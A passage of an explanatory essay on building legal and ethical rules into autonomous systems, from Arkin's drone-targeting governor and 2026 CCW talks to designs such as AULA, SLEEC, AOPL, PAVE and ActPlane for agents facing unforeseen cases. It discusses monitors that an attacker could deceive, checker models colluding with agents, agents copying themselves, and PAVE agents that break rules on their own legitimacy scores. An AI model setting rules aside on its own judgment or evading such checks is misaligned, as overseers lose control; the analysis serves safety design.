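A program can reliably test some of the conditions for an attack, but others require someone to interpret what a person is doing. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Question | What a program can record | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the target inside the authorised zone? | Its coordinates | Nothing, if the position is right |
| May the drone use this weapon here? | The weapon type and the orders | Nothing |
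| Is a hospital nearby? | The distance to listed hospitals | A clinic that opened in a school yesterday |
| Is this person a civilian? | Clothing, location, a visible rifle | A shepherd who carries a rifle against wolves |
| Is a civilian taking part in hostilities? | Digging beside a road at night | Whether he is laying a bomb or clearing a drain |
| Has a fighter surrendered? | Raised hands, a dropped weapon | A wounded man who can't raise his hands |
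| Is the expected civilian harm excessive? | An estimate of deaths and damage | How much the military advantage is worth |

The first three rows concern places and equipment, simple facts that can determine whether a prohibition applies. In a second simulation by Arkin and colleagues, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor blocks the attack because it classifies cemeteries as cultural landmarks. That prohibition would not have applied if the soldiers had held the same funeral in an open field.

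The next three rows fall under *distinction*, the legal requirement to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so whether a person may lawfully be attacked can change within minutes. A fighter who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains protection. In this case, the governor's published algorithm reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. The paper does not explain how a drone would recognise a surrender from the air.

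Objects raise the same problem. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians, looking the same throughout. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, radars and warships. A legality check would then test what kind of object the target is, rather than how people are using it. The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which they would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering fighters.

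### Classifications that the governor cannot check

The governor receives only a label for the shepherd, such as "combatant", and a measure of certainty, which it compares with a threshold set before the mission. If the label is wrong but the certainty is high, the drone may attack a civilian even if every rule works correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that accurate identification of targets, with a usable measure of uncertainty, is "a major assumption of this research".

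A high certainty threshold helps only if the certainty is accurate where the drone is flying. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians. In tests where half the people were fighters, a "combatant" label was therefore right 95% of the time, and the software reports that figure as its certainty. The drone then flies over a town where 20 of the 1,000 people are fighters. It labels 19 fighters and 49 civilians as combatants, so only 28% of its "combatant" labels are right. The software still reports 95% certainty for each one, so they all pass a threshold of 90%.

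Better sensors would reduce this error, and so would adjusting the certainty to account for the number of fighters in the town. However, that number would be hard to know because fighters have good reason to look like everybody else.

### Why proportionality resists encoding

Even an attack on a real military target is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. This is the rule of *proportionality*. As a predicate, it might read

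$$\text{Excessive} \iff E[H] > L(A)$$

where $E[H]$ is the expected civilian harm, $A$ is the military advantage that the attacker anticipates and $L(A)$ is the most harm that this advantage can justify. A program can estimate the first quantity from blast radii and the number of people nearby, though with considerable error. The second depends on the rest of the campaign. Destroying a convoy may matter a great deal if it is carrying fuel to a battle, and very little if the battle ended an hour ago. No treaty supplies the function $L$, because the law compares civilian lives with military advantage without providing a common unit for them.

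The governor avoids this problem by having people choose the necessity level and fill in the table beforehand. This lets lawyers inspect the table and argue about it before anyone is in danger. But if the fuel convoy turns round and heads home, the level stays at 2 unless someone notices and changes it. The labels are also imprecise. Arkin and colleagues describe the necessity in these simulations as "relatively low" in one passage and "moderate" in another, and a one-step difference on the scale can decide whether the people in an apartment building are at risk.

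Human commanders have no function $L$ either, and they disagree about real cases. But a commander can consider a fact that nobody listed, such as the end of the battle, and can explain her decision to a court.

### The argument from undecidability

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler argue in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) that a program can fail even when it has all the facts and everyone agrees on the right answer.

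Englert and colleagues give a military example in which self-driving cars link by radio to travel in convoys. Terrorists have corrupted the control software of some cars, and whole convoys have crashed. The army sends autonomous drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read the software. A drone must use deadly force if the software is malicious, meaning that some input would make it run a harmful instruction, and must otherwise spare the convoy. Englert and colleagues prove that no program can always make this decision correctly.

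The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will ever finish running on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly in every case. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there is a perfect checker, which always determines whether any input would make a car's software run the harmful instruction.
2. Take any program $B$ with any input $y$. Write car software $A$ that receives a string of $n$ symbols and runs $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps. If $B$ finishes within those steps, $A$ runs the harmful instruction. Otherwise $A$ stops harmlessly.
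3. If $B$ finishes after a million steps, a string of a million symbols triggers the harm. If $B$ never finishes, no string does.
4. The checker's verdict on $A$ would therefore reveal whether $B$ ever finishes, for every $B$ and $y$. Turing's result makes this impossible, so the perfect checker can't exist.

The proof is sound but has little practical significance. It shows that every checker fails on some software, but not how often. Englert and colleagues concede that such cases "might or might not be rare and artificially construed". The proof also depends on inputs of unlimited length. If a car's software accepts inputs only up to a fixed length and always finishes running, a checker could in principle try them all. Limits on time and computing power would prevent this in practice, since 300 yes-or-no signals have more combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe.

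The theorem also does not prevent a checker from limiting its errors to false denials. A drone could test one input after another and attack only if it found one that triggered the harmful instruction. It would then never destroy a convoy with clean software, but it might search too long and let a corrupted convoy crash, which would be a grave false denial. Schneider's monitors make a similar trade-off when they enforce a stricter rule than the designer wanted.

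Most decisions about targets don't involve reading another program. The drone lacks facts about the man digging beside the road, but nothing about him is undecidable in Turing's sense. Englert and colleagues treat missing information as a separate dilemma that defeats humans as well as robots, and they don't claim that a human could always judge the cars' software correctly.

Their theorem is more relevant to inspecting a weapon's own software. No general tool can certify every program a manufacturer might submit, so they recommend that the manufacturer supply a specification and a proof that a computer can check. This is feasible because proving one carefully written program correct doesn't require a method that works for all programs. They also worry that a government might cite the theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a provably unavoidable malfunction, though this would be a poor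 excuse for attacking a misidentified shepherd.

### Arkin's replies

Arkin is convinced that unmanned systems can behave better than human soldiers in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. One of his reasons is that a robot does not need to defend itself. A frightened soldier may shoot at a car that approaches a checkpoint too fast, whereas a robot can wait and risk its own destruction. Arkin thinks robots should be designed to put civilian lives above their own existence, but he accepts that there is no guarantee their builders will do this.

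Arkin also relies on the default that the robot may not fire if the certainty about a target is below the threshold, though it can move to get a better view. He told Weng in an interview that much of the encoding of the law uses ordinary predicate logic, which "doesn't have to be deep because it is so explicit in many cases".

The last reply holds for the kill zone and the hospital, but not for surrender or excessive harm. Holding fire by default is a better answer, at least where little is lost by waiting, but it protects the shepherd only if the classifier reports low confidence about him. The comparison with soldiers is the right kind of test, since a ban that left more civilians dead would be hard to defend. But it requires evidence that the governor's simulations can't provide, because they don't measure how often either the governor or soldiers would err in a real town. Robots' errors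 may also be more uniform than soldiers' errors. If one drone mistakes a shepherd's stick for a rifle, every drone with the same software is likely to do the same.

Much of what Arkin wants is possible without letting a machine decide to attack. A governor could check a human operator's shots and block those aimed at a listed hospital. It would sometimes block an attack wrongly, but it would never start one. The dispute is mainly about whether a governor's "fire" verdict should be enough to launch an attack. It is unclear whether any army has used this design that way. Arkin told Hyman that he had received little or no feedback after handing in the project and did not know whether the US Defense Department intended to use it.

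### What governments had agreed by the end of 2026

States discuss the subject mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The group's chair said these include a requirement of "control and human judgment" to ensure that attacks comply with the law, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

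Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of an earlier session on the text, shows why the difference mattered. Israel objected to the earlier word order because readers might take it to require ongoing human control over the weapon. It argued that people can also exercise judgment through a system's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Singapore opposed a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgment throughout an operation, because air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming threat. Canada said that control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack.

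The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate and limit them. The simulated drone's commanders chose the kill zone, the necessity level and the certainty threshold. Those choices might count as enough human judgment on Israel's reading, but on the ICRC's it would be doubtful whether people had controlled the effects of a bomb that the drone dropped hours later, near a taxi nobody had foreseen.

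The drone would probably fall within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The chair explains in another United Nations transcript that the description depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended it for. Sending a weapon against a particular formation that personnel have identified is different from giving it a class of targets, such as "enemy convoys", and letting it choose among them.

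States agreed on the words but not on their legal force. Türkiye said in the same session that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. Russia said that human control was important but that each state should decide its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The July draft already lacked both of the ICRC's proposals, which were to ban targeting people and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature.

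The treaty's review conference in November then did not authorise negotiations on a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The ICRC regretted the outcome, while Switzerland, which presided, called it a significant step forward.

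No protocol to the convention currently forbids states specifically from letting a machine apply the rules of distinction or proportionality. The existing law of war still binds the state and the people who order the attack, and an attack that violates it is unlawful even if a governor returns a "fire" verdict.

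## What can a system do when its rules do not fit the situation?

The simplest response to an unforeseen situation is to refuse to act. Arkin's governor withholds fire when a target is uncertain, and a booking check refuses a cancellation that no permit rule covers. Designers have also proposed systems that ask a person, apply an exception, let a language model judge the case, or even break the rule. Each of these responses needs a trigger, which is often the weak point, because a program that applies an unsuitable rule reports no problem.

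### Refusing or stopping

A great advantage of default deny is that it doesn't need to recognise a novel situation as novel. But it is safe only if doing nothing is safe, and an unusual event can change that. A care robot that stands still when no rule permits it to act is usually harmless, but during a fire it may block the corridor.

In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) give an example of how obeying a rule can cause harm. They simulated a small town in which language models play the residents. A fire breaks out in a café, and the people inside have to cross a junction against a red light to escape. Agents built on an earlier, general-purpose design broke the rule at only 12% of the moments when it blocked them, and some queued at the red light while the kitchen was on fire.

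The agents saw the fire but carried on with their plans for the day because their software gave it a low importance score. The software's instructions reserve the highest scores for rare social events, such as a break-up or a college acceptance. The fire scored 29 out of 100 on average, in the same range as everyday events such as a light turning red. An evaluation that counted only rule violations would have rated the agents as well behaved.

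### Asking a person

A system can escalate the decision to someone with the authority to make it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) include escalation in AULA (Autonomy Under Law Architecture), the system they propose in *Law at the Speed of AI* for controlling the AI agents that companies use to deal with each other. A program checks each action against the agent's contracts and its mandate, a document that sets out what the company allows the agent to do. The program then returns one of four verdicts: allow, deny, escalate to a named person, or forward to the central system that holds the agent's current authority.

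AULA refuses an action that falls outside a contract with another company. If the action is within the contract but outside the agent's own mandate, or the program can't tell how to classify it, a person decides. If that person approves, the program carries out exactly the action they saw. This catches some unforeseen situations, because no clause clearly fits them, but it misses those in which a clause clearly fits but is unsuitable.

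On the day of the ash cloud, 700 of the cancellation requests matched no permit rule. If a staff member needs ten minutes for each, the requests would take 117 hours of work, and a team of ten would need almost 12 hours to finish them. Waymo's remote staff faced a similar backlog when San Francisco's traffic lights failed.

The effect on reviewers' attention is harder to measure. Blycha and colleagues write that a high volume of requests wears reviewers down through automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestion too readily), decision fatigue and disengagement, until they approve by reflex. A manager can see a queue growing, but reflexive approval shortens the queue, so it can look like efficiency.

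AULA limits how many requests an agent may escalate. If an agent exceeds the limit, the software reduces the agent's permissions or requires a second approver. This protects reviewers from a faulty agent that floods them with requests, but it would work badly during an airport closure, when most of the extra requests are genuine. AULA also records who approved each action, so a company can trace careless approvals. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not address the quality of a reviewer's judgment.

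Salesforce has tried to make approval more convenient by connecting OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for confining agents, to the chat service Slack, where a team member can approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. Blycha and colleagues think this may be adequate for a low-risk action inside one company. For riskier dealings with other companies, they object that a chat message doesn't establish whether the approver had the authority to approve.

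A company can also let a model answer the requests. Zheng and colleagues tested this with ActPlane, the system that enforces rules in the core of the operating system. They prepared 190 sequences of programming work, 114 of which broke a rule. When a model decided on each tool call, the agent complied in only 44 of the 114, and the model wrongly interfered in 28 of the 76 permitted sequences. Many of the violations happened inside scripts, where a reviewer who sees only the tool call would miss them too. The main tests used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better, but the result gives little support for handing approvals to a model to save people's time.

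Asking a person about a whole class of requests at once would save more time. In AULA, a learned component would analyze the reviewers' decisions and propose a new clause when they consistently approve the same kind of action. The person responsible approves the clause once, and the rules then allow those actions without escalation. During the closure, a manager could settle 340 requests by approving refunds for one airport on one day. The component would first have to group the requests by airport, which it can do only if the airport is among the facts it receives.

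### Exceptions written in advance

Rule writers can foresee many exceptions and include them in the rule. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns they express, have a format for this. Each rule has a trigger and a required response, followed by *defeaters*, which are conditions that cancel the response or replace it with another.

Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023), in *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, use the example of a drone that looks for fires at a warehouse. It should warn people before it films them, but a loud alarm close to a person is unpleasant. In plain words, one of its rules is:

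```
When the camera starts, sound the alarm,
   unless a person is nearby, then return to base,
   unless the temperature is above 35 °C.
```

If the camera starts on a cool day and the drone detects nobody, neither defeater applies and the drone sounds the alarm. If it detects a person, the defeater about people replaces the alarm with a return to base. If it detects a person and the air is hotter than 35 °C, the defeater about temperature cancels the return to base too, and the drone may stay and film. The researchers treat such heat as a sign of a nearby fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy.

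| Person nearby | Temperature | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| No | 20 °C | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | 20 °C | Return to base |
| Yes | 60 °C, from a fire | Nothing, so the drone may film |
| Yes | 36 °C, on a summer afternoon | Nothing, so the drone may film |

In the last row, an invented case, there is no fire and the drone films a bystander without warning. The defeater is meant to apply when something is burning, but it tests the temperature because the drone can measure that. Exceptions can therefore cause false permissions just as other rules can, and this one would do so on every hot day.

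Exceptions can also make rules conflict. Another sample rule requires the drone to sound the alarm when a person is nearby, and a third forbids it from returning to base for five minutes after the alarm. If all three were in force on a cool day, a drone that obeyed the alarm rule at once could not return to base for five minutes. Yaman and colleagues translate the rules into a formal language so that a program can search for conflicts and redundant rules before anyone uses the drone.

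A SLEEC rule can handle a failure with an unforeseen cause, provided its author anticipated the failure itself. For example, a rule can require a drone to sound an alarm "within 2 seconds, otherwise return to base". The drone then returns to base if the alarm does not sound in time, whether because the loudspeaker is broken or because another rule forbids the noise. Defeaters cannot do this, since each one tests a particular fact that somebody thought to include.

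De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, enforce rules of this kind while a robot is working. Their robot helps diabetes patients with exercises. When a patient stops exercising, it waits a minute and shows the next exercise. One of its rules has three exceptions, and the last one that is true takes priority:

1. If the patient did too few repetitions, the robot encourages her.
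2. If it has already encouraged her, it asks on its screen how she wants to continue.
3. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

A patient who did too few repetitions, has already received encouragement and now has a painful knee meets all three conditions, so the robot calls the nurse. The order of the conditions affects what the rule requires. If the condition about encouragement had come last, the robot would have shown her a menu instead.

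De Sanctis and colleagues tested the software in simulation and on a real robot, and found that it kept the robot to its rules with negligible delay. Staff can also add or remove rules while the system runs, so they can correct a missing exception sooner, but a person still has to discover that it is missing.

### Strict and defeasible rules

The SLEEC drone's exceptions all belong to one rule. When an exception comes from a separate rule, perhaps written by someone else, the system needs to know which rule takes priority. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) extends the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), which distinguishes two types of rule for this purpose. A *strict* rule always holds when its condition is true. A *defeasible* rule contains the word "normally" and may have exceptions. A strict rule overrides any defeasible rule that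 conflicts with it, and an author can give one defeasible rule priority over another.

In AOPL, with simplified names, the airline could write the two conflicting rules about the stranded passenger's basic economy ticket like this:

```
d1: normally not permitted(change)  if basic_economy
d2: normally permitted(change)      if airport_closed
prefer(d2, d1)
```

Both conditions are true for her. The last line gives the closure rule priority, so the change goes ahead. Other ways of writing the same two rules lead to different results:

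| The ban on changes | The closure rule | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible | Defeasible | Closure rule first | Permitted |
| Strict | Defeasible | None needed | Forbidden |
| Defeasible | Defeasible | None stated | Two possible answers, one for each rule |
| Strict | Strict | Not available | A contradiction |

An airline that makes its ordinary rules defeasible can later add an exception without rewriting them. However, anyone who can add a rule and give it priority can also override a safeguard. Prohibitions that should always hold, such as a ban on cancelling another customer's booking, are better made strict.

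AOPL also exposes some gaps in the rules by classing an action as *underspecified* if the rules neither permit nor forbid it. Default deny hides these gaps because the program refuses an action whether a rule forbids it or no rule mentions it. If the program distinguished the two, it could refuse forbidden actions and escalate underspecified ones. The case with two possible answers is also a useful warning that the policy's writers never decided which rule takes priority. Tummala and Inclezan regard such ambiguity as a flaw in the policy and leave its handling to later work.

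Neither signal would help the passenger whose plane returned to its departure airport. A rule plainly forbids her refund and no other rule contradicts it, so the program would detect nothing unusual.

Some systems act without asking when their rules do not cover a situation. An earlier version of Tummala and Inclezan's work gave agents a "normal" mode, which looked for the shortest plan that broke no rule and could include underspecified actions, and a "risky" mode for emergencies, which ignored the policy. Tummala and Inclezan replace the risky mode with penalties for each violation, so that an agent in a hurry still prefers the least serious ones. In their simulated city, one plan takes a car through a "Do not enter" street and then along a 45 mph road at 65 mph. Each violation carries a three-point penalty, for a total of six. Following the same route at 45 mph reduces the total to three.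 The old risky mode treated the two plans as equal because they have the same number of steps.

Like the ranked traffic rules, penalties help when every option breaks an existing rule, but they can't account for a harm that no rule mentions. The penalty values also need to be set carefully. On the initial scale, failing to stop for crossing pedestrians carries a three-point penalty, the same as entering the wrong street, and the researchers later refine that penalty.

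### A model that can only tighten the verdict

A language model can consider facts that no predicate covers, but an attacker may deceive it. Blycha and colleagues reduce this risk in AULA by letting the model influence verdicts in one direction only. A contract can pair an open-ended clause, such as a duty not to mislead customers, with precise clauses that a program can test. The precise clauses only add limits, such as a maximum payment, so they don't have to capture the meaning of the open-ended one.

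Suppose an agent runs an online shop and starts advertising false discounts. It stays below its spending limit and deals only with approved suppliers, so every precise clause in its contract allows the action. An evaluator named in the contract (a person, a model or both) can compare the advertisement with the duty not to mislead and escalate the case before the advertisement appears.

A component trained on the reviewers' past decisions can step in as well. It may deny an action, escalate it or require a further approval, but it may not turn a refusal into a permission. Leaving out forwarded cases, one can rank the verdicts from loosest to strictest as allow, escalate and deny. The design then amounts to

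$$V = \max(V_{\text{rules}},\, V_{\text{model}})$$

where the maximum is the stricter of the two verdicts. If an attacker completely deceives the model, it returns "allow" every time and $V$ equals $V_{\text{rules}}$. The company is then no worse off than it would have been with the rules alone, as long as nobody has loosened the rules in the expectation that the model would catch mistakes.

Under the formula, the model can prevent false permissions, such as refunds for passengers who received their business-class seats free of charge, but it can't reverse a false denial. It may also add false denials, because a model that refused everything would satisfy the formula. Blycha and colleagues therefore let the contracts limit how far the model may tighten the rules, since a wrongful refusal could put the company in breach of a contract with a customer or supplier.

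They also worry that the model may share the agent's mistakes or cooperate with it, especially if both are copies of the same system. A contract can require a different model for the check. This probably reduces the risk, but different models learn from much of the same text and may still misjudge an unusual case in the same way.

AULA detects problems by comparing each agent's behaviour with a pattern that its contracts define as normal. If an agent suddenly opens new network connections or starts copying itself, the system can reduce the agent's permissions before it breaks any rule. The comparison does not detect a change in the world if the agent keeps behaving as usual, as when it processes cancellations during an ash cloud just as it does every day.

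AULA is a proposal, and nobody has yet measured how much it reduces unlawful actions. Blycha and colleagues point to a related experiment at Flinders University in Australia, where researchers put fixed rules about sources, citations and refusals around four leading models. Every model improved across about 12,600 scored answers. However, the experiment covered single answers to questions about public services, and the researchers excluded agents from their recommendations.

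### Breaking a rule for a good reason

PAVE lets a model decide to set a rule aside, which AULA forbids. The name stands for its four stages: perception, assessment, verdict and emulation. An agent first lists what it sees, including any danger and how distant and severe that danger is. It then scores several considerations from 1 to 100, including the risk of being caught, the benefit of breaking the rule and what other people are doing.

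The most important score is legitimacy, written $\ell$. The model has to consider whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether a lawful action would achieve the same result. Each agent also has a threshold $\tau$, and

$$\text{violate} \Rightarrow \ell \ge \tau$$

If legitimacy is below the threshold, the agent must obey the rule, however large the benefit of breaking it. If legitimacy reaches the threshold, the agent may break the rule but doesn't have to.

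Yehia and colleagues tested this in three situations. The table gives GPT-4o results for the full system, the same system without the threshold, and the general-purpose agents that queued at the red light. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Measure | PAVE | Without the threshold | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the traffic rule to escape the fire | 81% | – | 12% |
| Breaks unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
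| Obeys a traffic officer during the fire | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Jaywalks when late for a meeting, after seeing others do it | 4% | 39% | 58% |

The agents treated a fire differently from a late meeting. They broke only the rule that stood in their way, and one of the paper's illustrations shows them leaving an unattended bicycle alone as they escape. They soon obeyed the traffic lights again after leaving the area of the fire, and two agents too far away to notice it never broke a rule. Without the threshold, the agents were much more likely to copy the jaywalkers, which suggests that the separate legitimacy score helps prevent this.

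The researchers wrote the fire into the simulation and passed its severity and distance to the agents as data, so these results don't show that a model can recognise a justified violation in a situation its designers had not considered. They tested no case in which people would disagree about whether the danger justified breaking the rule, and none with conflicting authorities. They also counted obedience to the officer as success, but an officer who holds people back near a burning building could be wrong.

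The threshold is also less firm than the formula suggests. The model is only instructed to apply it, and the same model supplies the legitimacy score. A program could easily enforce the comparison, but it couldn't ensure that the score is honest or accurate. If an airline used this method, a customer could invent a convincing emergency and raise $\ell$ as much as a real one would. The model also derives each agent's $\tau$ from a description of its character, so a cautious agent gets a higher threshold than a daring one. That makes sense for simulating townspeople, but the people responsible for a working robot should choose its threshold themselves.

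Rule-breaking is easiest to defend when waiting could kill someone, independent sensors confirm the danger, and no person can answer in time. In an airline's booking system, a high legitimacy score would be a better reason to escalate a request than to approve it.

### Reasoning about a new conflict

PAVE considers one rule at a time. Harder cases arise when several duties apply and the system can't fulfil them all. Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, propose five steps for an agent in such a case:

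1. Recognise that the conflict is new.
2. Work out what kind of conflict it is.
3. Look for further information that might matter.
4. Propose several courses of action, compare them and choose one.
5. Carry it out and check whether it resolves the conflict.

The kind of conflict determines which solutions can work. Two rules may contradict each other directly, or they may be compatible in general but the agent has too little time or fuel to satisfy both. The agent may also not know enough to tell whether it can comply.

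In one simulation, for example, pirates attack four merchant vessels at once and an uncrewed ship can reach only one. Ranking the rules doesn't help the ship choose, because it has the same duty to protect all four. Across 1,000 simulated attacks, the ship avoided more ransom on average when it considered both each vessel's value and the chance of arriving in time than when it went to the nearest or the most valuable vessel.

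The best choice changes when a memo from headquarters reports that more merchant vessels now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. A ship that ignores the memo wastes effort on vessels that don't need its help. But the ship should give less weight to a random social media post, so looking for more information also requires judging its source.

In another simulation, the ship has urgent orders to return to port when it learns that a sailor fell overboard some way back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 nautical miles, but the sailor may be up to 15 miles behind. In some runs, a ship that weighs the rescue against its orders sees the sailor and then turns away to save fuel, although the calculation looks reasonable overall. Jones and colleagues argue that people treat a rescue as a duty once they have seen the person in danger. In this simulation, a policy that never abandons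 a sailor in sight achieved nearly the same overall results.

Sometimes a system can remove the conflict by choosing a better action. If pirates attack while an unidentified object is drifting nearby, the ship can send a small aerial drone to mark the object with a beacon. The ship can then deal with the pirates and return to the object later. The standing instructions mention the drone only for tracking lifeboats, so the agent has to recognize that it would also work here.

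No existing system carries out all five steps. The researchers have built early prototypes, but in their simulations they supplied the relevant facts and strategies themselves. They also examined ten earlier approaches, and none covered all seven kinds of knowledge they consider necessary.

Recognising a new conflict is the least developed step. Jones and colleagues compare it to *out-of-distribution detection*, which means spotting inputs unlike those a system learned from, and they note that it has to happen before the agent acts on its usual policy. But rules can fit an unusual input and fail to fit one that looks ordinary. The ordinary traffic rules apply to a bright purple van even if a self-driving car has never encountered one. The stranded customer's five-day-old economy booking looks just like thousands of others, so a detector that examined only her booking would miss the problem.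 It would also need data showing that an airport with hundreds of daily departures has had none since six in the morning.

### New rules during the task

An agent can write a rule after it has learned the details of its task, instead of reasoning afresh about each action. In ActPlane, a programming agent told to "run the tests before committing" reads the project and finds that the test command is "go test". It then writes a rule that blocks saving a version of the code unless the tests have passed since the last edit. The operating system enforces this rule, so it still applies if the agent later forgets the instruction or runs the commit command from inside a script.

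Letting an agent write its own rules would be dangerous if it could also relax the ones it received. ActPlane prevents this by arranging programs in a hierarchy of *domains*. If $D$ is the domain of a helper agent,

$$\text{policy}(D) = \text{policy}(\text{parent}(D)) \cup \text{local}(D)$$

The helper inherits every rule of the agent that started it and may add its own, but it can't remove or weaken an inherited rule. The core of the operating system checks each addition and rejects any that would falsely satisfy an exception in an inherited rule. For example, if an inherited rule applies "unless the tests have passed", an agent can't get around it by adding a rule that falsely labels the tests as passed.

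An attacker who controls the agent can therefore make it write useless rules, but the inherited rules still apply. So Zheng and colleagues treat the agent's own rules only as help for a non-malicious agent that makes mistakes. Rules that have to withstand an attack must be in place before the agent starts.

In the test with 190 sequences of programming work, ActPlane led to the right outcome in 75.8% of cases. The rate was between 45% and 49% for three other methods, including the model that judged each call. Much of the gain depended on telling the agent which rule it had broken and how to comply. With the same enforcement but a refusal without this information, the rate fell to 53.7%.

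The errors came largely from how the model wrote the rules. ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 permitted sequences, and in 17 of these the model had written a rule that was too broad. In 28 sequences, a violation went uncorrected. When the researchers showed the model what had gone wrong and let it revise its rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of the 28 correctly. This is encouraging for maintenance, but the retest used the same cases, so it doesn't show how the revised rules would handle other unforeseen situations.

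In a second experiment, the agent wrote rules while it worked, and it submitted 110 changes to them over 21 programming tasks. Its score on the checks specific to the user's request was 9.9 points higher than with no enforcement, and its score for following rules was 2.8 points higher.

The researchers also tested 361 office and personal-assistant tasks that could lead an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking passwords. A model read each task description beforehand and wrote rules for it, which the working agent could not change. Without the rules, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 tasks. The rules prevented 78 of these violations, but they also interfered in 16% of the tasks that the agent would have completed safely without them. Most of the harm they missed occurred where the operating system couldn't detect or evaluate it, such as in a chat message or inside a separate database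 service.

For 58 of the 361 tasks, the model found nothing concrete to forbid and recorded that it had written no rule. An operator could use that record to decide which tasks need closer supervision. In general, though, an agent adds a rule only if it identifies a need for one, and ActPlane does not alert it when it has overlooked something.

### The ash cloud under each remedy

The remedies differ in which errors from the airport closure they could correct. The 60 passengers in the last column had given up their refunds for the free seat.

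| Remedy | 340 stranded economy customers | 60 passengers in free business-class seats |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever no rule covers | Wrongly refused | Wrongly refunded |
| Escalate whatever no rule covers | Staff decide, after a long wait | Wrongly refunded |
| Exceptions written in advance | Refunded, if the authors thought of closures | Refused, if the authors thought of free seats |
| A model that can only tighten | Wrongly refused | Refused, if the model sees the terms of the free seat |
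| A model that may override a refusal | Refunded, if it believes them | Wrongly refunded |
| Rules added by the agent | Wrongly refused | Refused, if the agent has read those terms |

An airline could correct some errors of both kinds by combining escalation with a model that can only make decisions stricter. It would still struggle to notice that the 60 refund requests are novel, because the clearest signs of novelty are that no rule applies or that two rules conflict, and neither is true of these requests.

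Somebody has to look at actions that the check has allowed in order to find such cases. This need not take long. The program approved 150 business-class refunds that day, 60 of them wrongly. If a member of staff had picked ten at random and compared them with what the passengers had paid, she would have had a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake. If she had done this before the end of the day, she could have stopped the remaining refunds.
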